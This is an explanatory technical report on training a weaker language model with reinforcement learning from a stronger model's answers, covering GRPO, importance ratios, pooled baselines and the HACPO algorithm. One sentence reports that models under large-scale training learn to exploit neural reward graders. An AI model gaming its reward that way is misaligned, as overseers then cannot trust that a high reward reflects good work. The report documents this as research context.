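# Reinforcement learning among language models of unequal ability: can a weaker model safely learn from a stronger one?

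## What it means for one language model to learn from another

Large language models are neural networks that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. After teaching a model to predict ordinary text, developers usually put it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. Most developers train one model at a time this way. Some research groups now train two or more on the same tasks and let each learn from the others' answers, scores or feedback as well as from its own. The models usually differ in ability, and it is not obvious how training together affects the weaker one, meaning the one with the lower average success rate.

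Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a platform for solving mathematics problems. The firm that runs it has a small model for users who want an immediate answer and a larger one for requests that need more accuracy. Both models train on the same problems. Each writes tens of thousands of attempts, a program marks them, and each model learns only from its own. The firm has paid for both sets of answers, so it seems wasteful not to let the small model learn from the large one's solutions, and perhaps vice versa. Whether this would improve the small model depends on how the training works.

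### Learning from answers that a program can check

The firm in the example uses *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as training on tasks whose outcomes a program can verify. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a mathematics problem, DeepSeek's model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. For a programming problem, a compiler ran the code against test cases. A checking program of this kind, called a *verifier*, usually returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and does not check the reasoning behind the answer. DeepSeek did not use neural networks to grade reasoning problems, because it had observed that models under large-scale training learn to exploit them. With these rewards,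 plus one for using the required format, an early version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

DeepSeek trained it with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm from the earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model first samples a group of complete answers, or *rollouts*, to the same problem: 64 in DeepSeekMath, 16 in DeepSeek-R1, and commonly eight in experiments with several models. The verifier gives each rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$. The algorithm takes the group's mean reward as the *baseline*, its estimate of the reward to expect on this problem, and computes for each of the $G$ rollouts an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse than expected that rollout did:

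$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict the baseline. GRPO doesn't need this second network, which saves a good deal of memory.

Suppose that two rollouts out of eight are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Two times 1.73 and six times −0.58 cancel, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always do. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ roughly in the direction

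$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model, seen as a *policy*, gives to rollout $o_i$ on problem $q$. The correct rollouts become more probable and the wrong ones less so, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can go. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, which Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter answers. A blunder halfway through a solution that happens to end well gets the same push as the good steps around it.

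Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. With one correct rollout in eight, the lone success gets an advantage of 2.65; with four correct, each success gets 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that this weights questions differently depending on their difficulty, and omits the division, so that when one rollout in four is correct, it gets 0.75 and the others get −0.25. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this simpler form equals, up to a constant factor, the difference between each rollout's reward and the average of the others'. In either version, a wrong answer gets a more negative advantage in a group of good answers than in a group of bad ones, so it matters a great deal whose answers make up the group.

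### When all eight attempts fail

If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. (The standard deviation is 0 too, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the problem, though the developer has paid to generate eight full answers. The same happens when all eight are right, but less is lost because the model already solves the problem. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) is named after this failure, and *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) notes that it becomes more frequent as training goes on, because the model learns to solve the easy problems every time but still fails the hard ones.

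This affects hard problems severely. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail eight times in a row with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%. If it succeeds one time in a hundred, the probability is 92%. Using 32 rollouts takes four times as much sampling and lowers the probability of complete failure to 19% in the first case, but only to 72% in the second.

One remedy, the training recipe in *DAPO* (2025), discards problems whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This makes each update more useful but leaves the hardest problems unlearned. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) addresses the waste of a fixed group size, which gives easy questions more rollouts than they need and hard ones too few. Other methods reshape the rewards so that a group with no correct rollouts still yields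 some signal. But as Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Beyond What You Sample*, such a signal can only push the model away from its failures and cannot supply a correct answer.

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, another model may already have a correct answer. Jang and colleagues separately trained two small models, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, with 3 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, and looked at the problems that one of them had failed in all eight attempts. SmolLM3 solved 47.9% of the problems Qwen3 had failed, and Qwen3 solved 18.7% of those SmolLM3 had failed. Zhang and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters had a higher success rate than its 4-billion-parameter partner on 627 of 7,424 problems, or 8.4%. Luck must account for part of these figures, since a model that fails eight times may well succeed on the ninth. But a lucky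 success is as useful for training as any other, because it still provides a correct answer that the learner lacks.

### Routes from one model to another

Training is *on-policy* when the learner has just sampled the answers itself, and *off-policy* when another policy wrote them. An older version of the learner counts as another policy. In one DeepSeekMath experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on correct answers sampled from either its initial version or its current version. The two runs did about equally well early on, but the run with fresh answers later did clearly better. Answers from a different model can differ even more from what the learner would write. Developers usually try to correct for this with an importance ratio, which is the learner's probability of producing an answer divided by the probability under the model that wrote it.

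The most direct way for one model to learn from another is for them to share material during reinforcement learning. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) compares three things models can share. The first is whole rollouts. The second is rewards alone, so that the learner trains on its own answers but measures them against a baseline that includes the other model's results. The third is a single verified solution, which the learner receives only if it has failed every time and a partner has succeeded. Each model keeps its own parameters and answers alone after training, unlike in merging, which averages the models' weights into one network, or in an ensemble, whose members vote. Both models can learn from each other, and they do not have to train at the same time. Jang and colleagues kept 84% of the benefit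 of their own sharing method when they used answers stored from a partner's earlier run.

A simpler method is to have the stronger model write out solutions and train the weaker one to reproduce them token by token, with no reward involved. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 this way. The stronger model provides only text and receives nothing back, so the developer can stop running it once the solutions are written.

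In *on-policy distillation*, the weaker model writes an answer and a stronger teacher scores each token. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, explains the method's appeal by comparing it with two alternatives. A model that copies solutions trains on text somebody else wrote, so it is poorly prepared for the situations its own mistakes lead to. Reinforcement learning with a verifier uses the model's own text but often gives only one score for the whole answer. Technical reports on Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all describe using on-policy distillation. The teacher has to run during training but is not needed afterwards.

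Models can also train as a team. Zhang and colleagues mention MALT, in which one model generates a solution, another checks it and a third refines it, and MAPoRL, in which models discuss a problem over several turns. The models exchange messages during the task and typically share a reward for the result, which doesn't show how much each one contributed. They generally still depend on each other after training, since a model that has learned to refine drafts needs something to write them. In CORY, a halfway case, two copies of one model work in sequence, and the second reads the first one's answer before giving its own. Because the copies periodically swap roles, either can work alone later.

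| Route | Whose answers the weaker model trains on | What reaches it from the other model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing rollouts | Its own and the other model's | Whole answers with their rewards, or one verified solution | Works alone |
| Sharing rewards | Its own | Success rates on each problem | Works alone |
| Copying solutions | The stronger model's | Written solutions | Works alone |
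| On-policy distillation | Its own | A score for every token | Works alone |
| Team training | Its own part of a joint attempt | Messages, and a reward for the joint result | Usually works with the team |

### What counts as safe for the weaker model

In this report, a way of learning from a stronger model is *safe* for the weaker model if it meets three conditions. The weaker model must become at least as able as it would have by training alone on an equal budget. Its reward must reflect what it did itself. And it must not pick up any unwanted trait from the stronger model.

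The ability test can mislead, because a model can fall below either its score before training or the score it would have reached by training alone. Zhang and colleagues tried the crudest form of sharing, *naive pooling*, in which both models train on one common batch of rollouts with no correction. They averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. Qwen3-4B, paired with a stronger model of the same size, fell from 63.5% to 58.3% with pooling but rose to 68.4% when trained alone. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, paired with a 4-billion-parameter model, rose from 33.8% to 42.5% with pooling and to 46.7% alone. A developer who compared only the second model's scores before and after pooling would see a gain of almost nine points and miss that training alone would have added about four more.

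Pooling gives each of two models twice as many answers to learn from without extra sampling, so a fair definition of "equal budget" might allow a model training alone twice the rollouts and twice the updates. Zhang and colleagues also ran this comparison, and the solo scores changed little, to 69.1% for Qwen3-4B and 46.5% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The choice of algorithm made more difference. All these solo scores come from GSPO, a close relative of GRPO, and Qwen3-4B reached 71.7% when trained alone with GRPO.

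A model can do well on benchmarks and still fail the other tests. *Reward misattribution* means that training strengthens behaviour that did not earn the reward, because it credits the wrong model or the wrong step, or calculates credit against the wrong baseline. For instance, a weak member of a strong team can receive full reward for its partners' work. A mathematics score does not show whether a model has unwanted traits, so a developer has to look for them separately.

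### How two models can differ

Zhang and colleagues sort pairs of models by what separates them. Some differ only in training stage. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct have the same architecture and the same number of parameters, but the second has had further fine-tuning, and it entered their experiments at 78.9% against 63.5%. Others belong to one family and differ in size, like Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. The widest differences lie between families, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, which can have different architectures, training objectives and tokenizers. (A tokenizer is the component that cuts text into tokens.)

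This ordering reflects how different the models are, not how far apart they are in ability. Size is also a poor guide to ability. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, OctoThinker-3B averaged 21.2% on five mathematics benchmarks after training alone, lower than the 31.2% averaged by the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

A model can't directly use a token sequence from a model with a different tokenizer, so the answer is usually converted to plain text and retokenized with the learner's tokenizer. For Qwen and Llama, this barely changes the length. Zhang and colleagues found that the two tokenizers' counts for the same piece of reasoning, which averaged 700 tokens, differed by only 4%. Probabilities are harder to transfer. If one tokenizer keeps a word whole and the other splits it into three, the first model has no separate probability for each of the three pieces. Liu and colleagues approximate these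 probabilities by adding up the log-probabilities within each word and spreading the total evenly over the learner's tokens.

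## Why another model's answers cannot be trained on as if they were one's own

GRPO's update estimates how a small change in the learner's parameters would affect its average reward. The estimate is right only if the learner sampled the answers itself. Another model gives each answer a different probability, so training on its answers requires a correction. The exact correction is easy to derive, but it is so noisy on long answers that developers use approximations, which change what the learner learns.

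### The importance ratio

Let $\pi$ be the learner and $\mu$ the author, meaning the model that wrote the answers. For a single problem, the update the learner wants is a sum over all possible answers $y$:

$$g = \sum_y \pi(y)\, A(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)$$

When the learner samples its own answers, each one turns up with frequency $\pi(y)$, so a plain average over the samples estimates $g$. The author's answers turn up with frequency $\mu(y)$ instead. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\mu(y)$ gives

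$$g = \sum_y \mu(y)\, \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, A(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\rho(y)\, A(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

The factor $\rho$ is the importance ratio. If the author writes an answer ten times as often as the learner would, each copy gets a weight of one tenth. This works only if the author has some chance of writing every answer the learner might write, since an answer that never appears cannot be reweighted.

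### How noisy the correction is

Suppose a problem has only two possible answers. The learner gives each a probability of 0.5, and the author gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The ratios of the learner's probability to the author's are about 0.505 and 50. Their average over the author's answers is 1, as it should be, but their average square is $0.25/0.99 + 0.25/0.01 \approx 25$. In a group of eight answers from this author, the rare answer is missing 92% of the time, and the learner's update then has about half the proper weight and contains nothing about that answer. In most of the other groups, one answer has a weight of 50 and the other seven together have 3.5.

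The average square of the ratio always equals one plus the *chi-squared divergence*, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\rho^2] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\mu(y)} = 1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

Liu and colleagues use this in their Theorem 3. They treat a problem as a *contextual bandit*, in which the model makes one choice (the whole answer) and receives one reward. They assume that the author can write anything the learner can, that no advantage exceeds $A_{\max}$ in size, and that no gradient $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ is longer than $G$. The variance of the corrected estimate from one answer is then at most

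$$A_{\max}^2\, G^2\, \big(1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \mu)\big)$$

This is an upper limit. The real variance can be much lower, for instance if the answers with large ratios have small advantages.

The divergence is not symmetric. If the learner in the example had the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 and the author had 0.5 and 0.5, the average square would be just under 2. A learner that spreads its probability over several answers therefore gets very noisy updates from an author that almost always gives the same one, while a learner that strongly favors one answer can learn from a more varied author with fairly little noise. This makes learning harder for a weaker model that is still trying several approaches to a problem its partner always solves the same way.

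Longer answers make the noise far worse, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the squared ratio averages 1.01 at each token and the tokens are independent, the squared ratio for a 700-token answer averages $1.01^{700}$, or about 1,060. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) conclude in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that such exponential growth makes whole-answer ratios impractical for training language models. GRPO implementations usually give each token its own ratio instead. This avoids the long product, but it corrects only for the choice of the next token and ignores how unlikely the learner was to have written the preceding text.

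Researchers shared experience between learning agents before they tried it with language models. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in simulated games, such as robots fetching shelves in a warehouse. Each agent learned from its own actions and, weighted by an importance ratio, from the other agents' actions. In the hardest warehouse task, the agents ended with returns about 70% higher than agents that learned alone, and sharing added less than 3% to the running time. These ratios were much easier to handle than those between two language models of unequal ability, because each covered a single action rather than an answer of several hundred tokens, and the agents all started from random networks and tended to improve at about the same rate.

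### What clipping buys and what it costs

A common remedy is to *clip* the ratio, which means forcing it into a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Liu and colleagues show that with a range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, the average squared length of the update from one answer cannot exceed $(1+\epsilon)^2 A_{\max}^2 G^2$, however much the two models differ. Clipping keeps the updates stable, but their average is no longer the correct update. This error, or bias, is at most $A_{\max} G$ times the average amount by which clipping changes the ratio.

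In the two-answer example, clipping raises the ratio of 0.505 to 0.8 and lowers the ratio of 50 to 1.2. The average squared ratio falls from 25 to 0.65. But the two answers should have equal total weight, and after clipping their weights are $0.99 \times 0.8 = 0.792$ and $0.01 \times 1.2 = 0.012$. Over 98% of the weight is on the answer the author gives most often, so the learner is again training on something close to the author's distribution.

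PPO and GRPO use a slightly different form of clipping. They take the smaller of the clipped and unclipped objectives, which treats right and wrong answers differently. The objective is flat, and the answer contributes nothing, if the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1.2, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 0.8. But an answer with a negative advantage and a ratio of 50 keeps its full weight of 50, so one wrong answer that the author rarely writes can still dominate an update.

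*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) tested these choices on Llama 3 8B with grade-school mathematics problems. The stored answers came from the model's own starting version rather than another model, so the two policies were identical at first and drifted apart during training. PPO made little progress because most answers soon fell outside the clipping range. Unclipped ratios did well under the default settings, but when 60% of the stored answers were wrong and the researchers loosened a separate limit on the size of updates, the share of solutions without a usable answer rose from 12% to 31%. The paper's own method gives correct answers full weight whatever the ratio, and weights wrong answers by the ratio, capped at 1. A wrong answer that the learner would almost never write therefore has little effect on training.

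### A baseline that belongs to neither model

The other difficulty with pooling is that it raises the weaker model's baseline. Suppose a weaker model solves a problem in 20% of its rollouts, a stronger one solves it in 80%, and each contributes half of the group. The mean reward is then 0.5, so without division by the standard deviation, each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The weaker model's own rollouts have an average advantage of $0.2 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = -0.3$, whereas against its own mean of 0.2 they would average zero.

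This looks like a penalty for being the weaker model. On the model's own rollouts, however, it has no effect on the expected update. Subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward changes the expected update by $-b$ times

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the sum cannot change. Liu and colleagues prove this for pooled baselines, assuming the baseline doesn't depend on the answer it is applied to. A group mean does include that answer's own reward, but if the result isn't divided by the standard deviation, this only shrinks the expected update slightly.

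The choice of baseline does change the relative weight of successes and failures. The formulas for shifted baselines in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) give successes a total weight of $p(1-p-\delta)$ per rollout and failures $(1-p)(p+\delta)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate and $\delta$ is the amount by which the baseline exceeds it. For the weaker model, both weights are 0.16 when the baseline is its own mean. With the pooled mean they are 0.1 and 0.4, so the model learns mostly by making its failures less likely. The expected result is still the same because probability taken from wrong answers goes to correct ones.

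The cancellation fails when the weaker model trains on another model's answers. The table treats all correct answers as one answer and all wrong answers as another. It shows the expected update to the weaker model's *logit* for the correct answer, which is the score the model uses to calculate that answer's probability.

| Answers in the update | Baseline 0.2 | Baseline 0.5 | Baseline 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
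| The weaker model's own | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| The stronger model's, with exact ratios | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| The stronger model's, with ratios clipped to 0.8–1.2 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| The stronger model's, without ratios | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

With exact ratios (0.25 for a correct answer and 4 for a wrong one), the baseline again makes no difference, but it matters once a developer clips or drops the ratios.

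The stronger model's mean reward is 0.8, so an advantage measured against 0.5 can be split as $r - 0.5 = (r - 0.8) + 0.3$. The first part compares the stronger model's answers with one another. The second adds 0.3 to all of them, right or wrong, which amounts to supervised training on those answers. Cao and colleagues and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) both show that lowering the baseline adds this kind of imitation. When the stronger model trains on the weaker one's answers, whose mean reward is 0.2, the split is $r - 0.5 = (r - 0.2) - 0.3$, and the second part pushes the stronger model away from all of those answers, including the correct ones.

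*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) analyses the long-run result of such training without ratios. If the baseline is below the author's mean reward, the learner ends up better than the author and keeps a range of answers. If the baseline equals or exceeds that mean, the learner generally collapses onto a single answer and can end up worse than the author. In the example, the baseline of 0.5 is below the stronger author's mean of 0.8 and above the weaker author's 0.2, so the weaker model is in the first case and the stronger model is in the second. On problems where the usually weaker model does better, the positions reverse.

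The proof assumes a fixed author and a separate score for every possible answer that can be adjusted without affecting the others. Neural networks don't meet the second assumption, because training on one answer also changes the scores of others, so the proof does not guarantee that a weaker model gains from pooling. When Zhang and colleagues used naive pooling, Qwen3-4B performed worse after training than before, even though its partner was stronger.

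Arnal and colleagues advise a low baseline because a learner has little to gain from another model's failures, which it may never have produced itself. With a baseline of 0 and rewards of 0 or 1, the learner imitates the correct answers and ignores the rest. Le Roux and colleagues found wrong answers more useful than this suggests, as their method worked best when correct answers made up only 10% to 20% of the training set's effective weight. The findings are compatible because Le Roux and colleagues scaled down the effect of each wrong answer that the learner had become unlikely to write.

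### When pooling points the wrong way

With two answers, every update in the table at least raises the correct one. With three, the direction can be wrong. Proposition 1 in Liu and colleagues gives a case in which naive pooling lowers the learner's expected reward. One answer, $a_1$, is correct and the other two are wrong. With the proposition's small constant set to 0.04, the numbers are:

| | $a_1$ (correct) | $a_2$ (wrong) | $a_3$ (wrong) |
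|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's probability | 0.333 | 0.627 | 0.040 |
| Author's probability | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.920 |
| Advantage | 0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| Logit update from the learner's own answers | 0.222 | −0.209 | −0.013 |
| Logit update from the author's answers, without ratios | 0.124 | 0.170 | −0.295 |

The author nearly always writes $a_3$, a mistake the learner seldom makes. Lowering the probability of $a_3$ raises that of the other two answers, and most of the increase goes to $a_2$, the learner's usual mistake. The last two rows have a negative inner product (about −0.004), so a small step along the author's update makes the correct answer less likely.

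The proposition assumes a separate logit for each answer, a baseline equal to the learner's own success rate, and no ratios. Its author is also the weaker model, with a 4% success rate against the learner's 33%, so it directly shows a danger to the stronger model. But a stronger author can cause a similar loss. Suppose a learner gives 20% probability to its own correct solution, 1% to a different correct solution, and 1% to each of 79 wrong answers, and the author nearly always writes the second solution. An update towards that solution lowers every other logit in proportion to the answer's probability, so the logit of the learner's own correct solution falls twenty times as much as that of each wrong answer. After one step of size 1 with an advantage of 1, the learner's success rate falls from 21% to about 19.6%. It would recover if training on the author's solution continued, but a weaker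 model can get worse before it gets better even when everything it copies is correct.

Wrong answers from another model also create a longer-term problem. When a model trains on its own samples, a mistake that has become rare stops appearing, so training stops lowering its probability. In a batch that was stored earlier or came from another model, the mistake keeps appearing, and training can push its log-probability down without limit. When Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on stored answers without importance ratios, its accuracy rose and then collapsed, and by the end most of its output was degenerate.

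### A way to do without the ratio

Cao and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of updates, only two kinds can leave the best policy unchanged once the learner has reached it. The first kind uses whole-answer ratios. The second subtracts a *KL penalty*, $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, from each reward to discourage the learner from moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This second kind also needs a particular baseline, which the group's mean penalised reward provides.

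If a reference model gives a correct answer (reward 1) and a wrong answer (reward 0) probability 0.5 each, and $\beta = 1$, the best policy under the penalty gives them 0.731 and 0.269. The penalised rewards are then equal: $1 - \log(0.731/0.5) \approx 0.62$ and $0 - \log(0.269/0.5) \approx 0.62$. Their mean is therefore 0.62 however often the author writes each answer, so every advantage is zero, and a learner already at this policy stays there without any ratio.

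The best policy under the penalty still fails 27% of the time here, though a smaller $\beta$ lowers this rate. The guarantee that the learner will find this policy also requires the author's answers to cover everything the learner might come to write. A slightly lower baseline relaxes this requirement, because the added imitation keeps the learner close to answers that the data cover. These changes do not make ordinary pooling safe, because GRPO usually adds the penalty as a separate term after calculating the advantages, so the penalty cannot bring the advantages to zero.

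### Carrying probabilities between tokenizers

A ratio also needs the text's probability under the model that wrote it, and that model may have split the text into different tokens. Liu and colleagues' word-by-word approximation preserves the probability of the whole answer exactly if both tokenizers share the same word boundaries, but it does not preserve the probability of each token. For example, if the model that wrote the text gave the two halves of a word probabilities of 0.1 and 1, spreading the word's log-probability evenly would give each half 0.316. A whole-answer ratio would be unaffected, but the token ratios that GRPO clips would be wrong.

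When a token straddles two words or a word has no matching token, some log-probability can be lost. Losing an amount $\delta$ can make the calculated ratio wrong by a factor of up to $e^{\delta}$. For example, losing a single token to which the authoring model gave a probability of 1% makes the ratio a hundred times too small. In tests from a Qwen model to Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the average error in the transferred log-probabilities stayed below 0.03% for English texts of up to 8,192 tokens. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, which has few or no spaces between words, the error exceeded 120%. Using single characters instead of words reduced it to about 1% or less.

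With careful alignment, most of the mismatch comes from the models themselves. Before any joint training, 20% of token ratios between two small Qwen models fell outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, as did 32% between Qwen and Phi. At least one token had a ratio above 10 in about one in ten answers for the Qwen pair and one in five for Qwen and Phi.

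## Correcting shared answers for differences in ability

Zhang and colleagues keep the pooled batch and try to correct it for differences in ability. Their algorithm, *heterogeneous agent collaborative policy optimization* (HACPO), gives each model its own baseline, adjusts how much each one learns from the other's answers, and limits the effect of answers the learner would be unlikely to write. In most of their experiments, the weaker model ended up better than it would have been if trained alone, but it is less clear that having a stronger partner caused the improvement.

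### One baseline for each model

HACPO tracks each model's accuracy, smoothed over recent batches. For a learner $k$ and a partner $j$, the *capability ratio* $\omega^{(k,j)}$ is the learner's accuracy divided by the partner's. The learner's baseline is an average over everyone's rewards, with the partner's rewards multiplied by this ratio:

$$b_k = \frac{1}{nG}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \omega^{(k,j)}\, r_i^{(j)}$$

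Here $n$ models contribute $G$ answers each, and a model's ratio to itself is 1.

In the earlier example, the weaker model solves a problem 20% of the time and the stronger one solves it 80% of the time. If these are also their overall accuracies, the weaker model's ratio is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, so its baseline is $(0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.8)/2 = 0.2$. The stronger model's ratio is 4, and its baseline is $(0.8 + 4 \times 0.2)/2 = 0.8$. Naive pooling compared both models' rewards with 0.5, whereas HACPO compares each model's rewards with that model's own success rate. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the pooled rewards, which is 0.5 here.

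Each answer's advantage is calculated against the baseline of the model that wrote it. When the other model trains on that answer, HACPO multiplies this advantage by the ratio of the writer's accuracy to the learner's. The weaker model therefore makes larger updates from its partner's answers, and the stronger model makes smaller ones.

| Answer | Advantage under naive pooling | HACPO, when the author trains on it | HACPO, when the partner trains on it |
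|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model's, correct | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Weaker model's, wrong | −1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Stronger model's, correct | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Stronger model's, wrong | −1 | −1.6 | −6.4 |

For the weaker model, the stronger model's answers now have an average advantage of $0.8 \times 1.6 - 0.2 \times 6.4 = 0$, so it no longer imitates correct answers and mistakes alike. However, a mistake by the stronger model now affects the weaker model sixteen times as strongly as one of its own mistakes does (last row), before any of the discounts below.

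HACPO sets the baseline for a partner's answers at the partner's own mean reward. Arnal and colleagues expect a learner without importance ratios to start collapsing at that baseline. But a HACPO learner also trains on its own answers, which may prevent the collapse, at least in a short training run.

### Discounting unfamiliar answers

HACPO builds on GSPO, which replaces GRPO's separate ratio for every token with one ratio for the whole answer, normalized for length:

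$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and it stays close to 1 even when the exact ratio $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ is tiny. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on answers from Qwen3-4B-Base, $s$ averaged 0.896, compared with 1.00002 on its own answers. For a 700-token answer, an $s$ of 0.896 corresponds to an exact ratio below $10^{-33}$. An exact correction would give such an answer almost no weight, while HACPO's ratio reduces its weight by about a tenth. HACPO therefore avoids the enormous variance of exact ratios, but the learner still trains on something close to the author's distribution.

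Zhang and colleagues discount the ratio further by multiplying it by $s^\alpha$, which they treat as a constant so that no gradient flows through it. With $\alpha = 1$, an answer with $s = 0.896$ has a weight of $0.896^2 \approx 0.80$, and with $\alpha = 3$ the weight is about 0.64. A larger $\alpha$ concentrates learning on the partner's answers that most resemble the learner's own.

The last part is a clip that tightens with each update on the same batch. At the first update, $s$ for a partner's answer must usually lie between 0.8 and 1, and the lower limit then rises by about 0.025 per update. As the objective is written, an answer outside this range contributes no gradient. The clip tightens because the partner's answers would otherwise dominate the later updates, as more of the learner's own answers leave their allowed range of 0.9997 to 1.0004 with each update. By the fourth update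 the lower limit for the partner's answers is 0.875, not far below the average of 0.896, and a good share of them has probably dropped out as well.

### What the proof covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that the baseline is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the learner's expected reward. The proof averages over problems as well as answers. It also uses an ideal capability ratio, calculated from the models' true success rates, which are unknown during training.

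The formula on the project page by Zhang and colleagues can be badly wrong on a single problem, because it averages rewards within that problem but uses a capability ratio computed over all problems. Suppose the ratio is still 4 to 1, and on some easier problem the stronger model is right eight times out of eight and the weaker one four times. The stronger model's baseline is then $(8 + 4 \times 4)/16 = 1.5$, which is higher than any possible reward. The stronger model's eight correct answers each get an advantage of about −1.15, which becomes −4.6 in the weaker model's update and pushes the weaker model away from those correct answers.

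On a problem that the weaker model always fails and the stronger one always solves, the error is in a more useful direction, because the weaker model has no successes of its own to learn from. The stronger model's baseline is 0.5, and its solutions reach the weaker model with an advantage of 4.

These distortions shrink when the models are closer in ability. Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-1.7B-Base start at 67.6% and 48.3% on the MATH test set, a ratio of 1.4, so the stronger model's correct answers get negative advantages only on problems that the weaker model also solves more than about 71% of the time. The weaker model has little left to learn from such problems. The current proof uses the mean over the whole batch, which would keep the stronger model's baseline at 0.8 on every problem in the example and the advantages of its correct answers positive, but this baseline ignores how hard each problem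 is.

Zhang and colleagues bound how far the measured ratio can stray from the ideal one, but the bound is loose. With their batches of 128 problems and eight answers per problem, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that an ideal ratio of 4 (0.8 over 0.2) will be measured as between about 1.6 and 105. Real errors should be far smaller, since this is a worst case and HACPO smooths the accuracies over time. Still, the ratio is least reliable when a very weak model's accuracy is in the denominator, and that is the ratio that multiplies the stronger model's answers.

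None of this shows that the weaker model improves. The first version of the paper went further, with a theorem that the update from a partner's answers always has a positive inner product with the update from the learner's own. On the project page, Zhang and colleagues likewise described the "validity of the optimization direction" as rigorously proved. But the proof assumed what they called positive competence alignment, meaning that the answers the partner favors more than the learner does tend to push the learner in the right direction. This assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, and it fails in the earlier three-answer pooling example, where the partner strongly favors a mistake that the learner seldom makes. The current abstract claims a guarantee only for unbiased advantage estimation, which the mathematics supports.

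### How the weaker models did

The evidence that HACPO helps is therefore experimental. Zhang and colleagues trained six pairs of models and one group of three on about 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They made a single pass of 58 full batches, then tested the models on seven mathematics benchmarks. Under HACPO, each model wrote eight answers per problem and learned from sixteen, its own and its partner's. The main comparison was with a model that trained alone on sixteen answers of its own, and so had to generate twice as many.

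Some averages in the paper do not match the scores they summarize, so the table gives averages, in percent, recalculated from the individual benchmark scores. The column for training alone shows the better of GRPO and GSPO. A range means that the scores differ between versions of the paper.

| Weaker model | Stronger partner | Alone | Alone, double rollouts | Naive pooling | HACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
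| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.7 | 69.1 | 58.3 | 75.5 |
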